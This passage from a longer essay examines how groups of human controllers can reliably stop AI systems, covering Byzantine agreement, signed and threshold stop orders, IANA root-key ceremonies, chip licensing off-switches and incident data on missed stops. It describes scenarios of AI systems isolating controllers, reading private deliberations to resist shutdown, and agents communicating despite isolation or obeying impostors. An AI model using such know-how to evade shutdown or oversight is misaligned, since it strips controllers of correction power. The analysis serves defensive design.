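*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) describes a procedure that performs exactly this well. One member secretly picks a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in every message. Each member also tracks an information level, which reaches one when they have heard from everyone, directly or through others, two when they know that everyone else has reached one, and so on. At the end, members act only if they know the number and their level is at least that high. No two members' levels differ by more than one, so the group splits only if the number equals the highest level any member has reached. An attacker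 who cannot see the number has one chance in *R* of arranging this.

An attacker who can read the messages could see the number and cut the connection at exactly the right point. Controllers should not assume that an AI system can't break into their network. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, though their safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and the models had some accidental extra access.

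The procedure also does nothing to prevent a missed stop. If an attacker blocks every message, the controllers all agree but the system keeps running. To deal with that, the group has to decide how to interpret receiving no messages.

### Dishonest controllers

Suppose seven controllers each run one site, and each will shut it down after counting four votes to stop. Three vote to stop and three vote to continue. The seventh is dishonest, and tells the first three that she votes to stop and the others that she votes to continue. The six honest controllers all follow the rule, but the first three count four votes to stop and shut down their sites, while the others count only three such votes and leave theirs running.

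*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) asks how many honest people a group needs to prevent this. It reduces the problem to one in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All honest lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is honest, they must follow the order the commander sent.

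Three people cannot manage this if one of them may be lying. Suppose Ana commands two lieutenants, Ben and Chloe. Ana is honest and orders both to stop, but Chloe falsely tells Ben that Ana ordered her to continue. Ben must still obey Ana and stop, because she is honest. Now suppose instead that Ana is the liar, and orders Ben to stop and Chloe to continue. Chloe truthfully tells Ben what she heard. Ben has received the same messages as before, so he must again stop. By the same reasoning, Chloe must obey the order she received from Ana and continue, so the two honest lieutenants do opposite things.

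Adding a fourth person, Dev, solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what Ana ordered, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If Ana honestly orders a stop and Dev lies about it, Ben and Chloe each have two reports of "stop" and one of "continue", so both stop. If Ana sends the lieutenants different orders, they honestly report what they received, so all three compare the same orders and reach the same result.

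In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors. If a smaller group could do it, three people could each play the part of up to *f* members and tolerate one traitor among themselves, which is impossible. Seven controllers can therefore tolerate two traitors, but with Lamport and colleagues' method, passing a single order among them takes 156 messages, and sharing all seven votes takes 1,092. Computers can easily exchange that many messages, but it is too many for seven people using the telephone.

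Digital signatures make the problem much easier. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check. If Ana signs her orders, Chloe cannot convince Ben that Ana told her to continue, because she has no signed order to show him. If Ana signs two contradictory orders, Ben and Chloe can compare them, see that Ana is dishonest, and follow the default they agreed on beforehand. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge signatures, the honest members can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

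For the seven controllers, a valid stop order could consist of four signed votes. Anyone who receives all four can check the signatures, stop their own site and forward the order. The dishonest controller can no longer give different people different totals, because anyone who receives her signed vote to stop can pass it on. Alternatively, a signing key can be split among the controllers so that at least four of them must take part to sign a stop order.

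Signatures guarantee only that the honest controllers do the same thing. If four controllers sign a foolish order, or a thief signs one with four stolen keys, the honest controllers will all carry it out. Lamport and colleagues also assume that every message arrives and that people notice when someone fails to send one. In the coordinated attack problem, by contrast, the generals are honest but their messages may be lost. Real controllers may face dishonest colleagues and lost messages at once, and signatures don't help when messages are lost.

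### What should silence mean?

A controller who hasn't answered may be asleep, cut off or about to reply. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group reaches a decision if messages may take any length of time and even one member may drop out without warning. This holds even if everyone is honest and every message eventually arrives. The proof assumes that members can't use clocks or deadlines, and can't tell whether a silent member has dropped out or is just slow.

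Suppose three of seven controllers have voted to stop and three to continue, and the seventh hasn't replied. The others could wait for her, possibly forever, or go ahead without her. But she may already have received their votes, counted her own and acted on the result. Fischer and colleagues prove that every procedure of this kind has some moment when one silent member can hold up everyone else.

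Real controllers can set a deadline, which the proof by Fischer and colleagues excludes. They note that their result doesn't rule out practical solutions, which can make realistic assumptions about timing. But a vote sent just before a noon deadline may reach Ana at 11:59 and Ben at 12:01, so Ana counts it and Ben doesn't. Judging votes by the time written in the signed message is safer. Anyone who sees the same four votes will then agree on whether they form a valid order, whenever the votes arrive.

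Controllers also have an advantage over the groups in the proof, which must settle on one final answer. Controllers can leave a system running without making that decision final, then stop it when a valid stop order arrives, even a late one. Some sites may stop a few minutes after others, but an order that keeps circulating will eventually reach everyone still connected.

This still leaves the problem of too few votes. With two of the seven controllers from the earlier example cut off, a four-vote rule that counts silence as a vote to continue misses 26 percent of real dangers and stops for only 0.05 percent of false alarms. If silence counts as a vote to stop, the rule misses only 0.7 percent of real dangers but stops for 8 percent of false alarms.

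Whether silence counts as a vote to continue or to stop should depend partly on who might block the controllers' messages. If it counts as a vote to continue, an AI system that is trying to stay running can protect itself by isolating four controllers. Counting it as a vote to stop means that isolating them would shut the system down, but it also gives a criminal or a hostile state an easy way to cause an outage. So, as with a pause on which nobody votes, only systems that could do catastrophic harm should default to off.

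### Watched messages

A message that arrives intact can still do harm if the AI system reads it. Critch and Krueger describe a committee that oversees a powerful system and meets to discuss its performance. One member begins to suspect that the system should be shut down. If she proposes this and the others disagree, the system may find out and make a later shutdown harder, so she has a reason to keep her suspicion to herself.

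Suppose she thinks the committee would agree to a shutdown with probability 30 percent today, and 60 percent in a week, when she will have better evidence. If a failed proposal stays private, she can try today and again next week, which gives her a 72 percent chance of success. If the system learns of a failed proposal and prepares, the second attempt might succeed only 20 percent of the time. The two attempts together would then give her a 44 percent chance, so she does better to wait a week for the 60 percent chance, while the system keeps running. Several members could be waiting like this, each unaware that the others are worried too.

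Critch and Krueger first suggest ordinary remedies such as computer security and rooms where nobody can listen in. They also suggest checking the system's internals for signs that it is inferring private information from public facts. If it is, its developers could restore an earlier version that knows less and repair it so that it ignores such information. Their most unusual proposal is to design the system so that private deliberations do not affect its behaviour even if it sees them. They would build on fairness research, in which programmers try to stop a model's decisions from depending on characteristics such as race. For members who want individual privacy, they suggest adapting mathematical methods that limit how much anyone can learn about one person's influence on a result.

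A system that reliably ignored leaks would remove the member's reason to stay silent. But Critch and Krueger warn that people might then not notice leaks, because nothing would happen when private information got out. If an attacker or a malfunction later disabled this feature, the system could act on a large store of secrets. They also discuss systems that model how a committee deliberates in order to serve it better, and acknowledge that this conflicts directly with keeping the deliberations private.

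The committee needs privacy most when it suspects that the system is not behaving as its designers intended, which is also when it has least reason to trust the system to ignore what it sees. Looking inside the system may still provide useful evidence, but a closed room without network devices works whatever the system's intentions are. Controllers can also check for leaks by placing a decoy document where the system should not be able to read it and recording every attempt to open it. The record reveals a leak even if the system's behaviour doesn't change.

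Controllers shouldn't assume that isolation works. Perez notes that the OpenAI agents behind the July break-in exchanged more than 70,000 messages, even though they were supposed to be isolated. A system might also learn a lot without reading any private messages. If seven controllers who rarely meet all block out the same hour, an agent that manages their calendars could guess why.

It helps if the committee meets every week, whether or not anyone is worried, because then a meeting doesn't show that anything is wrong. If every meeting includes a secret ballot on whether to stop the system, no member has to be the first to propose stopping it. Some emergencies can't wait for the next meeting, so the committee should also hold unannounced drills that look the same from outside as a real alarm.

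### Checking an order without blocking it

The group needs at least one communication channel that does not pass through the systems being overseen. This can be hard to arrange because many office telephones use the same network and login service as email, so someone who controls the network may be able to listen to calls, redirect them or cut them off. Controllers could test their backup channel by switching off the main network during a drill and seeing whom they can still reach. This would show whether the backup depends on the main network, but not whether anyone can listen in.

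Controllers should meet in person before an emergency to exchange keys, telephone numbers and rules, because travelling to a meeting during one may take too long. Halpern and Moses' results explain why this preparation is so valuable. Rules that everyone agreed on together in a room can be common knowledge, but a new rule sent round during an emergency may not be. Meeting face to face also lets people see who is giving them a key.

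*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that obeyed a stranger using its owner's display name. Signed orders would have protected the agent, because the stranger did not have the owner's secret key. The signed text should also include the system to be stopped, the time and a serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could save a genuine order from an earlier drill and send it again.

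Keys can be stolen, so anyone who receives a drastic order should also call the sender back. They must use a number from the list that the group exchanged in person, since a forger can put any number in a message. They should confirm that the sender gave an order and check its details. If the group suspects that the network is compromised, the call should go over the separate channel.

Each check makes an order harder to forge, but also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose three companies must all act on an order, and each waits until it has confirmed the order by calling a controller back. If 10 percent of calls go unanswered, all three companies will act only 73 percent of the time. Letting each company call any of three controllers would raise this to about 99.7 percent, if the controllers' absences are independent.

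Controllers can also require stronger checks for orders that would do more harm if forged. In Shapira and colleagues' case, the agent's owner could probably have restarted it fairly easily. The worst damage came from deleting files and handing over administrative privileges, neither of which was needed to stop the agent. A single signed message could be enough for a short pause that leaves all records intact. A longer shutdown could require four signatures and a call-back, which controllers could arrange during the pause. No stop order, however many people sign it, should give its sender control of the system or permission to delete anything.

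## Can shared keys and chip controls carry out the group's decision?

Four signatures on a stop order prove that enough controllers agreed to it, but the order has no effect until a machine checks the signatures and halts. Cryptographers worked out decades ago how to divide a signing key among several people, and volunteers have helped guard one of the internet's most important keys since 2010. Chips that halt unless someone renews their permission are much further from being ready.

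### Dividing a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that only the other six can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir proposes an algebraic method to replace the locks.

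Suppose the secret is the number 5, and Ana and Ben should be able to recover it only together. Someone they trust picks a random slope, 3, and draws the line 5 + 3*x*. Ana receives its height at *x* = 1, which is 8, and Ben receives its height at *x* = 2, which is 11. When they compare shares, they see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so the secret, its height at *x* = 0, must be 8 − 3 = 5.

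Ana alone has one point, and lines of every slope pass through it. In ordinary arithmetic, she could learn that the secret is below 8 if she knew the slope was positive. Shamir's method therefore works modulo a prime number, here 17, so that counting returns to 0 after 16. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 16, the slope would be 9, because 16 + 9 = 25 and 25 − 17 = 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share. A real key needs a far larger prime, because anyone could try all 17 possibilities.

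Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1. For a four-of-seven rule, the dealer encodes the key in a cubic curve and gives each controller one point on it as a share. The group can still recover the key after losing any three shares, and a thief who steals only three learns nothing about the key.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. If the new line is 5 + 7*x*, Ana's share becomes 12 and Ben's becomes 19, or 2 modulo 17. A thief who stole Ana's old share and Ben's new one would calculate a secret of 14 instead of 5. If the group replaces its shares every month and destroys the old ones, a thief has to steal four shares in the same month.

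The key is still vulnerable when the group uses it. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that accepts cards from three executives, rebuilds the company's key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. If someone has tampered with the machine, it could save a copy of the key, and that person could then sign cheques without the executives.

Threshold signatures avoid this by producing a signature without rebuilding the key. In the example, the secret equals twice Ana's share minus Ben's, because 16 − 11 = 5. Suppose the text of a stop order, together with some public values, converts to the number 4. In simplified form, the signature is 4 times the secret, plus a random number that hides the secret. Ana picks 6 as her random number and sends 6 + 4 × 2 × 8, which is 2 modulo 17. Ben picks 9 and sends 9 − 4 × 11, which is 16 modulo 17. The signature is the sum of the two, 18, which is 1 modulo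 17. Computing it directly from the secret and the sum of the random numbers gives the same result, since 4 × 5 + 15 is also 1 modulo 17. But neither Ana nor Ben has revealed a share, and no machine has held the secret.

Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify a secure version of this method in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. The signers first exchange commitments to their random numbers and then send their contributions to the signature. The US standards agency NIST explains in *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* that ordinary software should be able to check the result like any other signature. A simple device with one public key could therefore accept an order signed by any four of seven controllers.

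However, the device would not learn which four had signed. Separate signatures show who signed, which the group will want to know if it later has to explain a bad order. They are probably the better choice when the receiving machine can handle several keys. NIST has not yet standardised threshold signatures. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October.

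### The keyholders of the internet

The domain-name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. IANA, the part of the internet body ICANN that manages the root, uses this key at a ceremony about four times a year. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that each ceremony signs the working keys for the next calendar quarter, which IANA divides into ten-day slots.

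The root key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without releasing the key. IANA keeps them in safes at two sites, in California and Virginia. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, one person carries out a written script while another watches and records any departure from it. Two more people open two safes, one containing the devices and the other the credentials that activate them. Activation takes three of seven smart cards, each belonging to a different volunteer called a cryptographic officer. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root.

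In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an officer describes holding a metal key to a box inside one of the safes and checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. Members of the public can attend the ceremonies, which IANA also broadcasts. A typical ceremony takes three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

IANA invites at least four officers in case one cannot take part. Another seven volunteers hold smart cards that can unlock encrypted backups of the key if both sites fail, and BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* reports that recovery takes five of them. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires these volunteers to prove every year that they still have their cards. It gives 48 to 72 hours after the announcement as the expected timing of an emergency ceremony,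 which would be far too slow to halt an AI agent. Controllers using threshold signatures could sign from anywhere, but they would give up the locked room and the witnesses.

The system came under strain twice in one year. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that maintenance staff found a fault in one of the safes on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California. A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). In *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, Davies (2020), the head of IANA, announced that the ceremony would start more than three days late. The delay did no harm because the previous ceremony had supplied signatures until the end of March.

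The pandemic was a more serious test. Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* on 31 March that IANA could not be confident of gathering the usual quorum, because some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. Spare officers were little help because the pandemic kept them at home too. Four volunteers sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them in April, as Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* describes. The staff produced signatures covering nine months instead of three because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony would be.

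This kept the internet's signatures valid, but it gave employees access that the rules reserve for outsiders. It also left the officers with no renewal to refuse for the rest of the year. That was sensible for the root key, because the main danger was that signing would stop. If controllers of a dangerous AI system signed nine months of permission in advance, they would give up their power to stop it by refusing.

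### A key to stop and a key to keep running

The root key must be used regularly to keep the system running. If nobody signs with it, the old signatures expire and computers that check them start to reject genuine addresses. A stop order needs a key that works the opposite way. Signing with it shuts the AI system down, so an accident that prevents the key holders from signing would leave the AI running.

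| | Key needed to stop | Key needed to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| **The controllers lose it** | They can no longer order a stop | The system stops and they cannot restart it |
| **A thief copies it** | The thief can stop the system | The thief can keep the system running |
| **The controllers lose contact** | The system keeps running | The system stops when its permission runs out |

The main attraction of default-off authorisation, which requires a key to keep an AI system running, is that stealing a key is usually harder than blocking access to one, especially if the controllers keep their shares on devices without a network connection. A system trying to stay on would want to cut the controllers off from a stop key, but it would have to steal a running key or trick the controllers into using it.

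Controllers now stop the system by withholding their signatures, so a higher threshold lets fewer of them stop it. If renewal takes five of seven signatures, any three controllers can stop the system by refusing. Refusal is much weaker under the root key's three-of-seven rule, because five officers would have to stay away, and IANA could still try the other site, which has its own officers.

A renewal can also fail by accident because too few controllers can be reached. If each of seven controllers is unreachable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a renewal that needs five signatures will fail about 2.6 percent of the time. With weekly renewals and only one attempt each, the system would stop this way a little more than once a year. Starting each renewal a few days early and retrying if it fails would prevent most of these stops.

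### From licence to halt

Default-off authorisation can be very simple. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an online essay, suggests running a computing cluster's power through a mechanical timer that a person has to reset before a deadline, for example within one week. The timer works like a dead man's switch, which acts when its operator stops responding, such as a train handle that applies the brakes when the driver releases it. A data centre could install such a timer now, provided it sits between the backup batteries and the machines, but anyone in the building could bypass it with a cable.

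A switch inside the chip would be harder to bypass. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls something the chip cannot work without, such as the routing of data, and does the following:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
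2. The block generates a nonce, a long random number for one-time use. The chip's owner sends it to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer, if willing, signs a licence for that nonce with a secret key and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. The owner can renew it with a new nonce and another licence.
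6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip, and the rest can no longer compute correctly.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. The block holds no secret that a thief could extract, because a public key can only check signatures. Petrie chose a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

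The allowance limits how much computing a chip can do, but a controller cares about how long it can run. An earlier design, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), includes a sample licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.65 billion cycles a second would use this up in about a week, and a chip running at half that speed would take about two weeks. An agent could therefore make its allowance last longer by working more slowly, although it would get less done each day.

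### An hour or a week

Suppose the controllers refuse to renew a licence while the chips are running at full speed. In the worst case, the danger appears just after a renewal.

| | One-hour licence | One-week licence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay before the halt | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Average delay | 30 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Longest delay if the owner has a spare licence | 2 hours | 14 days |
| Renewals per year | 8,760 | 52 |

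These delays begin only once the controllers have decided. If they take three hours to agree and hourly renewals continue in the meantime, the chips may run for four hours after the danger appears. Weekly licences could have kept chips running throughout the three-day break-in at Hugging Face, even if someone had refused renewal at the first sign of trouble. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more, so that owners can't save them up.

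Shorter licences cause more false stops. If the connection to the issuer fails for six hours, every chip on hourly licences halts. If weekly licences expire at evenly spread times and owners renew only at the last moment, the same failure halts about one chip in 28. Petrie recommends licences that last days, so that people have time to restore contact by satellite or deliver licences on a storage device.

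Halting a chip may also do harm, because it could be running something important. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts a chip to 1 percent of its performance, so an hour's work would take about four days. This might leave enough capacity to save records and hand over essential tasks, but an owner with a hundred slowed chips would still have the equivalent of one at full speed.

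Seven people cannot seriously consider 8,760 renewals a year, so software would have to issue hourly licences for them. To stop the chips, the group would then again need to issue a stop order, this time to the software. People could handle weekly renewals, but after a year without trouble the controllers may sign by habit. Their customers and employers will also expect them to sign, since each refusal would halt a working service.

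As a compromise, the controllers could sign a permission every day, and simple software could issue hourly licences to the chips while that permission is valid. A duty controller who can reach the software could stop the chips within an hour. If nobody could reach it, the chips would stop within 25 hours of the last daily signature. The software needs only a clock and a signature check, so the controllers could test it thoroughly in advance.

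OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar default for its own agents after the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that responders must pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Responders have to make a decision only when there is an alert, so the rule requires much less routine signing than a licence. But if the monitoring misses the danger, there is no alert to prompt anyone to stop the agent.

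### Which chips would obey?

Much of the technology is already used for other purposes. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that iPhones have hardware that blocks unauthorised applications and that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised. Some companies already sold hardware whose features depended on a licence. The think tank proposed a security module on data-centre AI chips that would block any chip without a current licence. It warned that commercial versions were not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection.

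Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and, in April 2026, still classed off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Once chips with off-switches are developed, spreading them widely enough might take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control over training runs even lower, as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype of such a system or settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

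Software could arrive sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that an update to firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could add licences to existing chips within a year if they had certain security features. Judging by Nvidia's public documents, its H100, then a leading AI chip, appeared to have them. But owners would have to install the update, and governments might have to compel them to do so or make it a condition of buying more chips. A firmware lock would also be a single point of attack, which is why the later design uses thousands of blocks.

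Several kinds of chip would remain outside the system. Nobody can add security blocks to existing chips, and some older chips may lack the features the firmware version needs. CNAS would mostly exempt consumer graphics cards, many of which can run smaller AI models. A manufacturer in a country that rejected the scheme could leave the blocks out.

As new chips are added, the unlicensed share of computing power would shrink fairly quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, about 96 percent of this computing power would be under licence after four years. The other 4 percent would still equal all the computing power that existed when the scheme began. An escaped agent might need only a tiny part of it, so chip licences look more useful for halting very large training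 runs, because it would be hard to gather enough unlicensed chips for them. For agents that run on a cooperative company's servers, revoking credentials is faster and doesn't require new hardware.

### Stolen and lost keys

A thief with the licence key could run any number of chips indefinitely. Petrie recommends that several independent parties share the key and keep their parts in hardware security modules. Different batches of chips should also have different keys. If a million chips came in 20 equal batches, a thief with one key could run only 50,000 of them. This helps only if the keys are kept in different places, because a thief who broke into a shared vault could take all 20.

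Replacing a stolen key would be very hard. The public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so the issuer could not make existing chips reject the thief's licences. The internet's root key can be replaced, but even that takes years. IANA delayed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because some computers did not seem ready (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026). It created another key in 2023 but had to retire it because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the hardware. The key created in 2024 took over on 11 October 2026, with reports of problems on some systems (JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). IANA plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

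Losing every copy of a licence key would disable the chips for good. The usual remedy is to store encrypted backups in several places, although each is another target for a thief. People can also lose their shares of a key without noticing. Suppose seven people hold recovery shares, any five of which can restore the key, and each person has a 5 percent chance per year of losing theirs. If nobody checks for ten years, there is a 58 percent chance that fewer than five shares remain. Checking every year and replacing lost shares reduces the chance of falling below five to about 4 percent over the same period. IANA can change its holders at an ordinary ceremony, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) lists replacing two of them among its objectives.

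### Tampering with the chip

An owner who cannot get a licence might try to alter the chip. Petrie's defence would make this tedious and risky, because an attacker would have to disable most of the security blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If a chip had 10,000 blocks and each alteration worked 99.9 percent of the time, the attacker would disable the required 5,001 on only about one chip in 150. The blocks would take up roughly half a percent of an H100's area.

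This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a flaw in their common design could defeat all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. Ansari doubts that the proposed 40,000 transistors per block would leave enough room to protect against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists resistance to such well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

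Ansari thinks that altering thousands of chips one at a time would not be worth the cost, even for a government. A government might instead corrupt the design or the factory to put the same back door into every chip. Inspectors could take sample chips apart and compare them with the approved design, but they would have to recognise a change that its makers had tried to hide. Ansari argues that chips need not be impossible to tamper with if inspectors can reliably find evidence of tampering later. Finding it later may be enough for a treaty between governments, but it would not stop an AI system already running on the altered chips.

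### Coercion and capture

If any three of seven controllers can stop a system by refusing to sign, a criminal or government has to coerce only three to shut it down, but five to keep it running against the others' wishes. Coercion may be harder to detect than with a stop order, because a threatened controller only has to not sign, which looks the same as missing the signing because of a missed flight. Drawing controllers from separate organisations and countries, as IANA does with its officers, makes it harder to coerce enough of them at once.

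Whoever controls an off-switch could also misuse it. A commenter on *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* worried that whoever controlled the switch could blackmail the AI system into serving them. That person could more simply blackmail the company that depends on the system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems, which might include those helping to contain it.

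Whoever has the legal power to renew chip licences would also have enormous leverage. In June the US government needed Anthropic's cooperation to withdraw two models. If it had issued chip licences, it could have let them expire whether or not the company agreed. Ansari warns that established AI firms might capture the licensing body and use it against smaller rivals or academic researchers, and that repressive governments might abuse it. Countries that import chips would have good reason to refuse hardware that a foreign government could switch off.

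Petrie would let chip makers deliver licences but not decide who gets them, because they have commercial interests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests that all or most of a set of governments should have to approve a licence, as Ansari recounts. If seven governments all had to agree, any one of them could halt every chip in the scheme. If four approvals were enough, halting the chips would take four refusals, but the three governments in the minority would have to trust the others with their data centres.

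Petrie also foresees licences that permit only particular models or tasks. The issuer could then withdraw permission for one model and leave a hospital's scheduling software running on the same chips, but it would also have a say in what everyone else may compute. A licensing body with that power should at least have to publish each refusal with its reasons, and let outsiders watch it sign licences, as IANA does when it signs keys.

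## Do people stop dangerous systems when they should?

Giving a controller a key or a vote doesn't ensure that they will use it. The closest thing to a record of how often people stop AI systems is Perez's study of AI incidents, which found no stop in about four out of five cases. He took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code them. He excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

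Perez was strict about what counted as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall docked its robots within days, but he did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over.

By that standard, 972 incidents had no stop. In 340 of them somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, and in the other 632 the necessary technology or authority was missing. The remaining 241 incidents did have a stop, which is about 41 percent of the 581 where one was available. Automatic cutoffs inside the system made only 32 of these stops, and institutions such as companies, agencies and courts made the rest.

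The table shows what was missing in the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but nobody had the means to make it.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The first three rows depend heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that technical limit more weight would move many cases into the technology column. The evidence on AI agents is thin. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving highly autonomous systems, but only six of those 30 were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and eight were robots.

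In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent, which is 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The finding that most incidents had no stop is therefore more reliable than the 41 percent figure, which depends on judging what somebody could have done.

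A database of harms also leaves out many stops that worked, because a system halted before it hurts anyone rarely makes the news. It can't show how often people stop safe systems, either. So 80 percent is not the rate at which the people in charge fail to stop dangerous systems. Estimating that rate would require a record of every occasion that called for a stop, including those that ended harmlessly. Airlines come close to having such a record.

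### Pilots who land anyway

An airliner's approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, sinking too quickly or not yet configured for landing. Airline rules generally require the crew to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a Flight Safety Foundation study, found that crews go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Up to 40 of every 1,000 approaches are unstable, and crews go around in roughly one of those.

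Some of the other 39 crews may have been right to land. Going around has its own risks, and crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Estimates of the danger of continuing an unstable approach vary. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) cites historical data in which unstable approaches were a factor in two thirds of approach and landing accidents, while IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* gives 26 percent for 2016 to 2020. But pilots who had landed from an unstable approach tended to think afterwards that they shouldn't have, rating their agreement at about 4 out of 6. Pilots who had gone around rated their agreement that they shouldn't have done so at 1.4.

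To find out why crews land from unstable approaches, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. They asked pilots who had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years to recall one or the other, assigned at random. Pilots recalling a landing rated the instability as much less risky (2.4 out of 6, compared with 4.2 for go-arounds). Neither fatigue nor company pressure made a clear difference. However, the events had happened about three years earlier on average, and pilots who remember landing safely may remember less danger than they perceived at the time.

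Safe landings may be part of the reason pilots ignore the rule against continuing unstable approaches. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which AIN reports has seen a worsening trend, warns that crews and airlines can take an uneventful landing as proof that the margin was acceptable. Controllers who let an AI system run through a series of alarms without visible harm would likewise learn to ignore the alarms.

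### Shutting down a refinery

On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a pipe leaking. The unit kept running for more than two hours while they looked for the source of the leak and tried to fix it. Then the pipe ruptured and the escaping vapour caught fire. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, Chevron had a policy allowing any worker to stop unsafe work, but nobody used it to shut down the unit in time.

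The fire led to a review by a governor's working group and then to a new state rule (CalChamber Alert, *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation*, 2017). Federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" and lets other employees only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, so a worker beside a leak could walk away but had no legal right to have the unit shut down. Perez explains that since October 2017 California refineries have had to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A California Legislature analysis of SB 966, a 2025–26 bill, lists the same two powers and explicitly includes contractors' employees.

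Under this arrangement, a witness has to go through only the operator, who can order the shutdown without a manager's approval. This is a sensible compromise where an abrupt halt can cause an explosion, because the operator knows the shutdown sequence. It would also suit an AI developer, where any engineer could recommend a stop and the engineer on duty could order it. But Chevron's workers already had permission to stop, so a clearer rule may not have been enough to keep the pipe from failing.

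### Halting a blockchain

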